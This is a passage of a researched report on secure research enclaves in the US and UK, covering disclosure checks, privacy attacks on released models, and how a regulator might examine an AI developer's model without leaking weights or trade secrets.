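In Five Safes terms, the Bureau accepts a weaker setting and makes up for it by being stricter about people and data. It admits only researchers who have already worked in a center, and it excludes some datasets. In April 2025, six other agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics, didn't allow any remote access to their projects.

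The Bureau seems to have become more cautious since then. In April 2025 it treated most of its own data as eligible, including records mixed with tax information. By June 2026, its application page listed projects using any tax information as ineligible. Under that rule, the economist couldn't work on her factory study from home, nor could most other people who study American businesses with Census data.

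### Getting results out, and leaving

When the economist has results she wants to publish, she puts them in a folder on the server with a memo describing the samples behind them and some supporting statistics. Her administrator and a disclosure officer check that the results don't reveal anyone's information and fall within the approved project. The Bureau then emails her the cleared files, typically about six weeks after she asks.

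Until then, she can't discuss the results outside the center, even with a co-author who has Special Sworn Status. She can't type them into an email from memory either. Mentioning that a particular company is in the data would also be a disclosure.

The handbook sets escalating penalties for researchers who skip this review. If the Bureau would have approved the results anyway, a first offence brings a suspension and a warning letter, usually copied to the researcher's department chair or dean. A second offence brings a one-year ban on new projects and normally a letter to the university president. After a third offence, the researcher can never apply again. If the disclosure broke the confidentiality laws, the Bureau suspends the researcher's status immediately and may refer the case to the Justice Department.

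The Bureau may also close the center, temporarily or permanently, after two or more breaches within twelve months. This gives the university a reason to care about how visitors behave, even though the data is not its own.

At the end of the project, the economist has to write at least one working paper, a technical report that other researchers could use to repeat the work, and a certification that compares the benefits she promised the Census Bureau in her proposal with what she delivered. The Bureau won't release her final results until it has the certification.

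She then hands back her badge. Her files stay on the server for two years before they go to backup tape, and she can reopen the project up to twice if a journal asks for revisions. She can take the results and any programs that the Bureau has cleared, but the oath still forbids her to repeat anything else she remembers.

### Statistics only

Researchers in the centers may use the data only for statistical purposes, in the legal sense described earlier. According to the handbook, nobody may use data collected for these purposes "to make decisions regarding a specific individual or business". The Census Bureau also rejects proposals for commercial, regulatory or enforcement uses.

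The findings can still affect people. Suppose the economist finds that a certain kind of factory pays unusually low wages. Congress could read her paper and raise the minimum wage, which would cost every such factory money. That's allowed, because her paper describes a group and the law applies to the whole group. But the Labor Department couldn't use the records behind her paper to choose which factory to inspect.

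The Congressional Research Service explains that a census report also can't be used as evidence without the consent of the person or firm that supplied it. Even a company's own copy of its census form is immune from legal process.

This strictness has a practical reason besides the promise agencies make to the people and firms who supply the data. The handbook tells researchers to avoid even the appearance of disclosure, because respondents who thought their answers had leaked would be less likely to cooperate, even if nothing had leaked. A factory owner who expected the Labor Department to read her survey answers might well give different ones.

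### Letting inspectors in

Most people with Special Sworn Status in the centers are researchers, but the Bureau can also grant it to someone whom federal law requires to "audit, inspect, or investigate Census Bureau activities". An auditor could therefore examine confidential records when checking, for example, whether Census staff had looked up their neighbours.

The status lets the auditor lawfully see the records, but another federal law must require the investigation. A regulator that merely thinks an inspection would be useful doesn't qualify on this ground. The auditor must also be inspecting the Bureau itself, not the people and firms in its files. She swears to observe the same confidentiality rules as the economist, so if she noticed a factory breaking the wage laws, she couldn't pass its survey answers to the Labor Department.

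However, she should be able to publish criticism of the Bureau. The confidentiality statute forbids publications that identify a particular person's or business's data, and the Bureau, as the subject of an audit, is neither a person nor a business. She could report that its staff had misused records and name the office responsible, as long as nobody could work out whose records they were.

Of all the people who can get Special Sworn Status, this auditor is the most like a regulator examining an AI company, because she is there to judge the host. Her job is easier in one respect, because the secrets she has to keep belong mostly to the public and she can report the Bureau's conduct without revealing them. An AI developer would be both the host and the owner of the secrets, and the regulator might need to criticise the same training methods that the company most wants to hide.

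## How do the UK's trusted research environments work?

In the UK, universities, statistical offices and NHS bodies run their own trusted research environments (TREs) rather than sharing a single network of research centers like the American one. Researchers usually connect remotely, and how much they can see differs a lot between TREs. One accreditation scheme covers TREs that hold government records, and the NHS has separate arrangements for patients' records.

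### One law, three accreditations

The *Digital Economy Act 2017* lets a public body share information it holds with researchers. If the information is about particular people or companies, someone must first remove identifying details and make it unlikely that anyone could work out who they are. The project and everyone who uses, prepares or hosts the data must be accredited. A public body that follows these rules doesn't breach any duty of confidence by sharing.

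According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions*, the Authority grants all accreditations, and a Research Accreditation Panel oversees the process. A project must be lawful, ethical, transparent and in the public interest, and the data must suit the research. A researcher must show suitable qualifications or experience, and may have to pass a course in using data safely. The owner of the data must also agree, and is free to refuse.

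Australian agencies had the same freedom and hardly used their law. British agencies seem more willing to use theirs. ONS counted 868 current projects in its own enclave in July 2026, but these can't all be attributed to the 2017 Act, because a separate law from 2007 also lets researchers use ONS's unpublished data.

Hosts face the most thorough test. The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments* explains that an applicant must supply evidence that it meets the security controls in ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and that its staff can handle data competently. Officials review the evidence and visit the site. ISO 27001 gives them a common standard to audit against, but it doesn't prescribe how to build an enclave, so hosts with quite different designs can meet it.

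In 2026 the Authority's register listed 13 accredited services. Eight could give researchers access to data, and the other five could only prepare it. Reviewers had rated all 13 "capable" for security, but five of the 13 only "maturing" for data capability. Three services belong to ONS, the Authority's own statistical office, so in those cases the Authority accredits part of itself and relies on the panel for independence.

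Anyone who receives identifying information under the Act and knowingly or recklessly discloses it can go to prison for up to two years. The Authority can also withdraw accreditation from a person, a project or a host.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation, which closed on 23 October 2026, set out new criteria for hosts. They would have to accept audits, report suspected breaches without undue delay, disclose relevant past incidents and block all access from outside the UK. The last rule could cause difficulty for SAIL Databank, a Welsh enclave that advertises itself as accessible worldwide.

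A regulator couldn't use this Act to examine an AI developer. The Act covers only information that public bodies hold, and it protects the identities of companies as well as people, so a study of a named developer's model would break the first condition. But it shows how an outside body can set conditions for a host and withdraw approval if the host breaks them.

### The Secure Research Service: records on a remote desktop

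ONS's main enclave is the Secure Research Service, which holds the detailed census sample. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) reported over 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active, and 142 datasets.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether pupils who miss a lot of school are more likely to end up in court. She checks the catalogue for the education and justice records she needs and applies online. ONS checks that the study is feasible, its data ethics center reviews it, the departments that own the data decide whether to allow it, and then the Authority accredits the project. ONS reports that in the year to September 2026, half of applications took 50 working days or less to approve. Preparing the data typically took another 17.

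She then gets a project space on ONS's system that contains only the datasets she asked for. She logs in through a remote desktop and works on individual records, one row per person, with names and other direct identifiers removed. She can sort the rows, plot them, run regressions and look into any that seem odd. Staff check any table she wants to take away before it leaves the system.

A researcher can use some datasets only in a safe room. She can use others from her office or home if her employer has signed a connection agreement with ONS. If her project combines several datasets, the strictest of their access rules applies to the whole project.

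A researcher can use machine learning in the service as long as it produces ordinary results such as tables, charts or code. But she can't bring a machine-learning model file in or take one out, so the service couldn't be used to examine an outside AI model.

ONS also built a newer cloud-based enclave, the Integrated Data Service, but said it would close in mid-2026. ONS's *Important update on the Future of the Secure Research Service* confirms that the older service will continue indefinitely.

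### SAIL: names in one place, records in another

Linking two sets of records about the same people normally requires someone to see who they are, so SAIL Databank, at Swansea University, gives the names to a different organisation. The university set up SAIL in 2007 with Welsh Government funding, and by 2019 SAIL held records on over 5 million people who had used public services in Wales.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a school programme prevents youth homelessness, and needs to link school records to housing records. Jones, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *A Profile of the SAIL Databank on the UK Secure Research Platform*, and the Welsh Government's *Administrative data research and data linking* describe the process, which works roughly like this:

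1. The organisation with the school records splits its file in two. One part has names, addresses and dates of birth, and the other has attendance and exam results.
2. It sends the names to Digital Health and Care Wales, an NHS body, and the school results to SAIL.
3. A program at Digital Health and Care Wales matches each child to a national register and replaces the name with a code, made by encrypting the child's NHS number. If the school file has no NHS numbers, the program finds the child by name, date of birth, sex and postcode.
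4. Digital Health and Care Wales sends SAIL the codes, along with each child's sex, week of birth and neighbourhood (an area of about 1,500 people).
5. SAIL encrypts the codes again and joins them to the school results. The housing records go through the same steps, so a child who appears in both has the same code in both.

The organisation that supplies the data sends a list of the children to Digital Health and Care Wales and their school records, without names, to SAIL. Only the supplier, which already held this information, sees both.

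Before the researcher can start, a review panel that includes members of the public has to support her proposal. SAIL then encrypts the codes again, differently for each project, so that she can't use them to join data from two projects. She works through a remote desktop, as she would at ONS, and SAIL logs her queries.

Jones and colleagues, who work on SAIL, accept that the databank as a whole is not anonymous, because encrypting the NHS numbers doesn't hide unusual combinations of facts. That's why SAIL also blurs or removes details that a project doesn't need.

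SAIL's founders considered leaving the data with its owners and running the analysis there. They decided against it partly because many public bodies' computer systems weren't stable enough, while Swansea already had powerful computers. So SAIL holds the de-identified records itself, but never the names.

### Why the NHS moved away from copies

The Digital Economy Act doesn't cover information that public bodies hold for providing health services or adult social care, so the NHS needed another legal route. Earlier NHS attempts to gather patient data in a central database and then send copies out to many places caused "huge public disquiet", according to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group that develops a system called OpenSAFELY. Three million people opted out of having their records used in research. The University of Liverpool's *UK’s £600 Million Health Data Research Service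 could unlock great benefits* (2026) names care.data as one of the failed national schemes.

By 2019, fewer than 800 people in Wales, or under 0.025% of the population, had opted out of SAIL. The Welsh may have trusted SAIL more, or fewer of them may have heard of it.

The Bennett Institute objects to copies of patient records even with the names removed. In OpenSAFELY's example, a dishonest user could find a celebrity's whole medical record by searching for facts that are already public. The same risk exists inside an enclave if the user can browse the copy. The British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and the privacy campaigners medConfidential had all objected to earlier national schemes for analysing GP records, but they wrote to the health secretary in support of OpenSAFELY.

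### OpenSAFELY: the code goes to the records

OpenSAFELY leaves GP records in the data centers of TPP and Optum, the two largest suppliers of GPs' record systems in England. Researchers send programs to run on the records there and get back summary results.

Suppose a researcher wants the average weight of patients with diabetes. She writes her program on her own computer and tests it on dummy data, which has the same columns as the real records but random contents. Once the program works, she submits it to OpenSAFELY, which runs it automatically on the real records inside the suppliers' data centers. A public website shows the job, who requested it and when it ran.

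She then logs in to a secure viewer called Airlock, where she can see her tables, graphs and any error messages, but not the patients' records. If she wants to take a table out, two trained people must approve it, which usually takes less than a week.

Some ordinary problems are harder to solve when the researcher can't see the data. In an invented example, 200 of her 10,000 patients were never weighed, and their surgeries entered 999 instead of leaving the box empty. The others weigh 85 kg on average, but her program calculates an average of 103 kg. At ONS she could sort the rows and spot the mistake in seconds. Here she has to guess what went wrong, write a second program to count the weights above 300 kg, and rerun the first without them.

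The Bennett Institute sees an advantage in this, because researchers have to settle on a hypothesis before they see the data and can't keep adjusting the analysis until they get the result they want. That's a good argument for a medical study, but a much weaker one for an investigator who suspects a problem with a dataset and doesn't yet know what to look for.

Researchers can keep their code private while they develop it, but OpenSAFELY publishes it with the results, or at the latest 12 months after it has run on real records. Under the government's terms for the service, quoted in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, NHS England should also publish the purpose of each query and the names of the people leading the analysis. Most enclaves publish a list of approved projects, while OpenSAFELY lets anyone check what a project did.

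Users sign an agreement that forbids them to copy or write down anything about the data. OpenSAFELY suspends a user while it investigates a possible breach, and can then ban the user's whole team or organisation.

OpenSAFELY's legal basis is still temporary. Until recently, researchers could use it only to study COVID-19. In June 2025, the health secretary told NHS England to open it to other health research, in a pilot that ends on 31 March 2027 unless the government extends it (Gray, 2025, *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025*). By January 2026, over 80% of GP practices had agreed to switch on the wider service (OpenSAFELY, 2026). NHS England charges £25,000 per project, according to the University of Oxford.

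The same month, researchers couldn't use the records at Optum because Optum and NHS England hadn't agreed on funding. OpenSAFELY described the closure as temporary, but it shows that when records stay with the companies that hold them, a funding disagreement can stop research even if nobody has misused any data.

### What each host has to trust

| | Secure Research Service | SAIL | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|---|
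| Where the records are | ONS's system | Swansea University's system | The GP software suppliers' data centers |
| What the user sees | De-identified records | De-identified records | Dummy records, then summary results |
| What the host has to trust | Users not to look for people they know or photograph the screen | The same, and the NHS body to match people correctly and keep their identities to itself | The software, the suppliers and the staff who check results |

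SAIL splits information about people between two organisations. One knows which code belongs to which person, and the other knows what happened to the person with that code. The split protects people from a dishonest employee in either organisation, but probably not from an employee in each working together.

OpenSAFELY relies on its users much less, but still a little. A dishonest user might be able to write a program that puts a single patient's details into a "summary" table, then view the table in Airlock before anyone had checked it. Airlock automatically restricts very large files and certain file types, but this wouldn't necessarily stop a small table. The better protection is that the program would stay on record under the user's name.

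Readers of the public log also have to trust whoever runs the system. Anyone can read the published code, but outsiders can't tell whether the log is complete or whether the data center's computers ran exactly that code. This probably doesn't matter much for OpenSAFELY, whose operators have no obvious reason to fake a study. It would matter more if an AI developer used the same kind of system to run a regulator's tests on its own machines.

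### The NHS's secure data environments

The NHS calls its own enclaves secure data environments. The *Secure Data Environment survey*, which collected public views in autumn 2026, describes a regional network in England that is open to the NHS, universities, drug companies, charities, local councils and care providers. Users must pass strict checks, and they can't take the data out.

A regional network is inconvenient for researchers studying patients across the country. The government's solution is the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), which OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026) describes as a government-owned company that will build on the regional network and give researchers a "single front door". According to Becaris Publishing, it will coordinate access without becoming a central store of data or replacing the existing enclaves. If so, the NHS will not repeat the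 plan that led 3 million people to opt out.

Digital Health's *NHSE seeking Health Data Research Service CEO and chair* reported that the plan in 2025 was to launch the first services of the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) by the end of 2026. In early December 2026, HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* still described the service as "being built". HDRS announced £7.2 million for eleven trial projects and said that 43 other projects were improving the technology. One of the eleven will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider health records. Researchers on all eleven will analyse the data in secure environments.

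Not everyone thinks the controls work. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says some researchers treat AI as an excuse to ignore patients' choices, and notes that HDRS has funding for only five years.

### How the American centers differ

The UK has many hosts, and a separate authority accredits those that hold government records, whereas the US Census Bureau manages the whole American network. British researchers can often work from their office or home, while American researchers have to start in a locked room. British researchers aren't sworn in as temporary staff, as the Bureau's researchers are, but their accreditation can also get them into other enclaves. They risk two years in prison, compared with five for American researchers.

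British law is also less strict about other uses of the data than the American census rules are. It bans passing on identifying information but makes exceptions for criminal investigations, legal proceedings and court orders. These exceptions don't apply to data that came from the tax authorities.

A regulator that copied the American arrangement would have to make its inspectors temporary employees of the AI company. If it copied the British one, it could accredit the company's enclave from outside, but it would need a law requiring the company to give it access, because British data owners can always refuse.

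## How are results checked before they leave, and would the checks work for AI models?

Every enclave described so far lets results out, so each one needs someone to check that a table or chart won't reveal what a particular person earns or a particular company sells. Statisticians call this checking "statistical disclosure control". Most of its methods use arithmetic that a curious neighbour or a business rival could also do.

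### Small groups

Suppose a researcher publishes the average income of dentists in a small town. If the town has one dentist, the average is her income. If it has two, either of them can double the average, subtract their own income and get the other's. With three, a dentist can only work out what the other two earn together.

The Census Bureau requires every figure that leaves its research centers to be based on data from at least three people, households or firms. Its *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) also lists higher minimums for figures based on tax records, in line with the Internal Revenue Service's requirements.

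| Area the figure describes | Minimum number of firms or homes |
|---|---|
| The whole country | 3 |
| A state | 10 |
| Part of a state | 20 |
| A ZIP code | 100 |

Researchers also have to round their results. A count below 15 appears only as "N < 15", a count of 1,270 becomes 1,300, and most other statistics keep four significant digits.

### One firm that makes up most of the total

Suppose four firms make a product, with annual sales of $90 million, $6 million, $3 million and $1 million. Their $100 million total meets a minimum of three firms, but the second-largest firm can subtract its own $6 million and conclude that the largest sells at most $94 million, which is only 4.4% above the true figure.

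The Census Bureau blocks totals like this with the p% rule, which it applies to business data from 1992 onwards. A total X passes if

X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁

where x₁ is the largest firm's contribution and x₂ the second-largest's. The left side is what all the smaller firms contribute, which is also the error in the second firm's guess. Here it is $4 million. If p were 10, it would have to be at least $9 million, so the Bureau would withhold the total.

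The Bureau tells the real value of p only to researchers who need it, because a rival who knew p could estimate a firm's figure more closely. Suppose the Bureau releases a total of $100 million, and the second-largest firm knows that its own share is $20 million. It can work out that the largest firm has at most $80 million. If it also knew that p was 10, it could lower that limit to about $73 million, because the Bureau would have withheld the total if the largest firm had any more.

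Some agencies have published their thresholds. *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994) quotes a rule from the US Economic Research Service that required at least three observations and allowed no respondent to account for 60% or more of the total unless that respondent gave written permission.

One firm can also dominate data about people. The Bureau gives the example of a sample of 1,000 workers, 950 of whom work for the same company. The sample meets the minimum number of people, but its average wage is nearly the same as that company's average wage. The Bureau therefore checks how the workers are spread across employers.

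### Two harmless-looking tables

A researcher publishes the total payroll of the eleven toy makers in a state, which is $48.2 million. Later she publishes the total for the ten that don't export, which is $41.5 million. Both tables meet the state minimum of ten firms, and suppose no firm dominates either total. Anyone who knows which toy maker exports can still do the subtraction:

48.2 − 41.5 = 6.7

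The exporter's payroll is $6.7 million.

The Census Bureau calls the leftover firm an implicit sample. Researchers must look for implicit samples and check that they pass the same rules as everything else. A sample of one firm fails, so the Bureau would refuse the second table. The researcher must compare her tables with each other, with her earlier releases and with anything relevant that the Bureau or other projects have published. The Bureau accepts that nobody can know about every earlier release, but expects her at least to keep track of her own.

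Readers can also use subtraction to work out a figure that an agency has left out of a row, if the agency prints the row's total. To prevent this, the agency has to leave out at least one more figure.

Sometimes working out a firm's figure takes more than two tables. Suppose four firms have sales of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and someone publishes the total for every possible group of three: 60, 70, 80 and 90. Two of these totals aren't enough to work out any firm's sales, but all four are. Each firm appears in three of the groups, so the sum of the totals, 300, is three times the firms' combined sales. Combined sales are therefore 100, and subtracting each group's total from 100 gives the sales of the firm left out.

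An attacker with enough published statistics can use the same idea to rebuild much of a dataset. The Bureau therefore limits how many estimates (roughly, separate numbers) one of its disclosure officers can release from the same sample. If the total exceeds 5,000, or one for every 30 people or firms in the sample, the request has to go to the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board. For a sample of 30,000 people, the second limit is 1,000 estimates. The Bureau adds up a project's requests over time, so researchers can't avoid the limits by splitting a large request into several small ones.

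### Rules or judgement

Fixed rules are quick, and researchers can apply them before submitting anything. But they can allow tables that reveal private information and block tables that don't. For example, a table might show that all 40 residents of a care home tested positive for an infection and none tested negative. It meets a minimum of three, and the Census Bureau doesn't treat zeros as a disclosure risk, but anyone with a relative in the home would learn that relative's result. A strict minimum of three would block a table showing that a county has two airports, which anyone can see on a map.

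A trained checker would catch the care home and let the airports through. But this kind of checking takes time, two checkers may disagree, and they need to know a lot of statistics. The UK Data Service's *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* has separate guidance for 18 kinds of output, including percentiles, maps and survival curves. Green and Ritchie support principles-based data governance more generally, which specifies the outcome and leaves people some freedom over how to achieve it.

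The Census Bureau uses both approaches. Under its *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), a disclosure officer can approve any request that clearly follows the rules. The board considers unusual or very large requests, and the officer can send it any others that look worrying.

The researcher does much of the work, supplying the counts and dominance figures behind each result. The Census Bureau also steers her towards results that are easier to check. It prefers regression models to large tables and strongly discourages her from taking out results she doesn't plan to publish. If she only needs to tell a conference that an effect is positive and statistically significant, she can ask for a faster review and leave the numbers in the data center.

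The Bureau's approval means only that a result meets the disclosure requirements, so the Bureau can release a paper that it thinks is wrong. The researcher has to include a disclaimer that her views aren't the Bureau's.

### Adding noise, and the order against it

Another way to stop subtraction is to change the numbers slightly at random, which statisticians call noise infusion. Suppose the Bureau adds $1.9 million to the total for the eleven toy makers and takes $1.4 million off the total for the ten. The published figures are $50.1 million and $40.1 million, each within 4% of the truth, so readers still have a fair idea of the industry's payroll. But subtracting one from the other gives $10 million for the exporter, which is about 50% too high.

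According to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), the Census Bureau protected the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses by swapping some households with nearby or similar ones. For the 2020 census it used differential privacy, which adds a calculated amount of noise. North Carolina's budget office (OSBM, 2026) says such methods let the Bureau publish more data about small places.

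On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department banned noise infusion in statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Under the department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the two agencies should normally use coarsening, which means rounding numbers, combining groups or giving ranges. They can leave figures out only as a last resort.

*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that Census leaders interpret the ban to include swapping, differential privacy and most published synthetic data. The agencies can still use probabilistic rounding, in which chance decides whether 12, for example, becomes 10 or 15, even though this also adds random error to the published number.

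The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) defends the order on the grounds that noise had raised concerns about whether the Bureau's statistics were accurate and trustworthy. That worry is reasonable, since a town that needs to know how many children live there doesn't want a deliberately altered count.

However, if agencies don't publish a noisy number, they often publish no number at all. Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026) reports that many experts expect agencies to publish less local detail instead of adding noise. Georgetown CCF, a health policy center that relies on census data, cites the Census Bureau's own simulation, which found that without noise the Bureau could publish only 10% of the figures it currently releases in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators.

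Critics also object to how the department made the decision. Mather (2026) notes that agencies had chosen their own methods for decades, and Georgetown CCF says the public had no chance to comment. Jarosz and colleagues, who oppose the order, say that Census leaders defended it at an August conference with anecdotes but no solid research, and that leaked documents link the order to plans to drop race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census form.

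At the same conference, Hart heard the Bureau's leaders say they weren't discontinuing any products (*Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, 2026). But two days later, according to Jarosz and colleagues, the Bureau indefinitely delayed its new figures from the American Community Survey, a major source of local statistics. The one-year estimates, which normally come out in mid-September, were due on 29 October (Census Bureau, 2026). In early December the Bureau was still working towards releasing the five-year estimates in January 2027 (Census Bureau, 2026). It plans to finish moving the survey to the permitted methods by 2029.

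The order doesn't directly cover researchers' results from the secure centers. In August the Census Bureau explained that outside researchers can still use other methods, including noise, as long as the report includes a disclaimer that the views are the researcher's own. This matters for studies of small areas because the Census Bureau often requires noise for places with fewer people than the least populous state. Only about 4% of individual counties have at least that many people.

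Researchers may still be affected. Jarosz and colleagues expect more people to need the secure centers as the public tables lose detail, and users already worry about the cost and the queues.

### Taking a trained model out

Researchers sometimes want to take a trained AI model out of an enclave. For example, a researcher might use hospital records to train a model that predicts which patients will need to come back. ONS doesn't let models leave its Secure Research Service, but bans like this make it harder for other scientists to reproduce results.

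Releasing the model is risky because it may contain some of the records it learned from. A decision tree, one of the simplest kinds of model, sorts patients using a series of questions, such as whether they are over 60 and whether they smoke. If only one patient ends up at the end of a branch, the tree has recorded what happened to that patient. A table with a count of one has the same problem. Another common type, the support vector machine, keeps some of its training examples in the finished model.

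Neural networks are harder to check because what they learned is spread across all their weights, so a checker can look through a file of weights, see nothing alarming, and still not know whether it's safe. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that TREs lacked mature processes for checking such models and relied on manual checking that was "likely not fit for purpose".

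In 2022 a UK project called GRAIMATTER set out to fix this. Its aim was to help TREs support AI projects securely (DARE UK, *GRAIMATTER*). The project's *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022) recommends ways for TREs to control what a trained model might disclose. The project also released software that TREs could use for the checks.

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, the software package that came out of GRAIMATTER and a later project, SACRO. The package checks a model before and after training.

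Before training, the package warns the researcher about risky settings. The default setting for a decision tree allows a branch to end with a single person, for example, so the TRE can set a higher minimum in a file that researchers can't edit. This spares researchers from spending days training a model that would fail the checks. The package also detects whether someone changes the settings after training without retraining the model.

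SACRO-ML attacks a trained model to see what it reveals about its training data. One attack tries to work out whether a particular person was in that data. This alone can be serious. If everyone in the data had HIV, for example, knowing that someone was in it reveals their diagnosis.

Another attack guesses a fact missing from a patient's record, such as whether the patient smokes. The attacker tries each possible answer and picks the one that makes the model most confident. This will sometimes work even for patients who weren't in the training data, because a useful model has learned general patterns about smokers. So the software compares the attack's success rate on patients in the training data with its success rate on other patients. If, for example, the attack could correctly fill in the missing fact for 30% of the first group and 20% of the second, the ratio would be 1.5. Smith and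 colleagues treat any ratio above 1 as a leak.

They also include deliberately pessimistic tests, which give the attacker more information than a real one would probably have, because nobody can control what new attacks people will try once a model has left the TRE. A good average result isn't enough, because a model that protects most patients can still expose a few.

This design is sensible, and it gives output checkers a readable report instead of a file of numbers. But Smith and colleagues don't report how many models pass, or how often a model that passed turned out to be unsafe. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* concludes that many issues remain unresolved and that checking models still requires specialists. Work on the problem has continued, and *GRAIMATTER guidelines and resources for AI model access* lists two presentations from autumn 2025 on a follow-up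 framework called RELEASE-AI.

### When the model is the secret

In an examination of an AI developer, the model is the secret, and the examiner wants to take out findings about it. The usual statistical rules would block every finding about a single developer, because each would fail both a minimum count of three and any dominance rule. The Economic Research Service could solve this problem by asking for written permission, but a regulator can't depend on the permission of the company it is investigating.

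But the weights of a large model have some natural protection that a census record lacks, because they take up an enormous amount of space. Take an imaginary model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

A written report of 50 kilobytes, or about 8,000 words, is 40 million times smaller than the weights. A dishonest examiner who took out one report a day, filled entirely with hidden weights, would need about 110,000 years to get them all. Even if she compressed each weight to a quarter of its size, which usually makes a model somewhat worse, she would need over 27,000 years. Limiting the size of what leaves is therefore a very good defence against stealing the weights, and secure hardware could enforce the limit automatically.

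Other useful material is much bigger than a report. When a model reads text, it processes it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer of the model, every token produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers study them to find out what the model is doing internally. If the imaginary model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 numbers of two bytes, then one token gives

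100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 megabytes

The activations for a million tokens, or several long novels, would take up about 3.3 terabytes, which is more than the weights themselves. A size limit high enough for an examiner to take out all the activations she wanted would also let the weights out.

Activations can also reveal weights. In the simplest kind of layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so someone who has enough inputs and outputs can solve for the weights, just as a reader can work out four firms' sales from four totals. For a layer with 16,384 inputs and 16,384 outputs, about 16,000 sufficiently varied tokens would be enough in principle, and their inputs and outputs would take up only about 1 gigabyte. Real models have more complicated layers, and rounding would introduce errors, but it would still be unwise to let people take out large sets of activations just because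 they aren't weights.

The examiner rarely needs to take the activations out of the enclave. To find out whether they show when the model is lying, she can train a small detector inside the enclave, test it there, and take out the percentage of lies it caught. The table applies the same approach to other kinds of output.

| Output | Rough size | What could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Written report with summary tables | 50 kilobytes | All of it, once someone has read it for secrets |
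| One score for each of 10,000 test questions | 40 kilobytes | The scores, or only averages if they reveal too much |
| A million answers from the model | 2 gigabytes | Statistics and a few quoted answers |
| Activations for a million tokens | 3.3 terabytes | Summaries that the examiner calculates inside |
| The weights, or an altered copy of them | Up to 2 terabytes | None |
| Training documents | Varies | Counts, descriptions and perhaps short extracts |

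### Why a size limit isn't enough

A single sentence in a report can give away a training method. Suppose a developer has discovered that its model learns much better if it is trained on mathematics before anything else. A rival could use that discovery without seeing a single weight. A sentence can also reveal private details from a medical letter in the training data. Someone who knows enough about AI to recognise a valuable training method therefore has to read the report before it leaves.

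The reader would also have to check whether subtracting one reported figure from another would reveal confidential information. If one report gives the total amount of text from the developer's eleven data sources, and another gives the total for ten of them, a rival can work out how much text came from the eleventh.

A rival could use the model's answers for distillation, even though a million answers of about two kilobytes each would take up only 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of the weights. If the developer already sells access to the model, a few dozen quoted answers would reveal very little. The developer would have more reason to worry about a million answers from an unreleased model, especially if the examiner could switch off the usual filters. The developer and the regulator could follow the Census Bureau and keep a running total of everything that leaves, including in earlier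 examinations.

They would also have to agree on what the person checking the report may object to. The Bureau's definition of approval would be a good start, since it covers whether a result reveals protected information but not whether the Bureau likes the result. Without such a limit, a developer could call an embarrassing finding a trade secret and refuse to release it.

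## How have these arrangements failed, and what do they cost researchers?

UK Biobank is a charity that holds medical, genetic and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers. In March 2026, the Guardian reported that researchers kept accidentally posting Biobank files on the internet. In April, someone offered other records, from the charity's online research platform, for sale on a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank closed the platform, and more than 28,000 researchers lost access to it.

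UK Biobank began sharing data in 2012 by sending researchers copies with names removed. Each institution signed a contract promising to protect its copy and delete it when the project ended. In 2021 UK Biobank opened an enclave, the Research Analysis Platform, because the volunteers' full genetic sequences were too big to send out. Researchers could still download most other data until mid-2024, when it stopped nearly all new downloads and told them to work on the platform.

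### Health records for sale

In June 2026, UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's report on the sales. On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, had emailed the charity to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba Group. Staff looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free, but three seemed to offer records about individual participants.

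The first listing offered records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Staff posed as a buyer and matched screenshots from the seller to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's leader said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. Staff traced another listing to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had also gained access through a registered researcher's account.

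The remaining listing included a screenshot of the code numbers that stand in for participants' names. Staff traced these to a joint project between two hospitals, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union, but the dataset on offer was one that UK Biobank had given to a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. In June nobody could explain how the first project's code numbers had got into the advertisement.

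A fourth case emerged after the story became public, when another anonymous researcher accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis, of using Biobank records without permission. Staff couldn't conclusively link the sample dataset they received to any project, but they traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University.

UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals from using its data, and Alibaba took down the listings offering it for sale. The committee believes nobody bought the data, although people investigating the listings got some from the sellers. It also admits that it relied heavily on the hospitals' accounts and had little chance to verify them.

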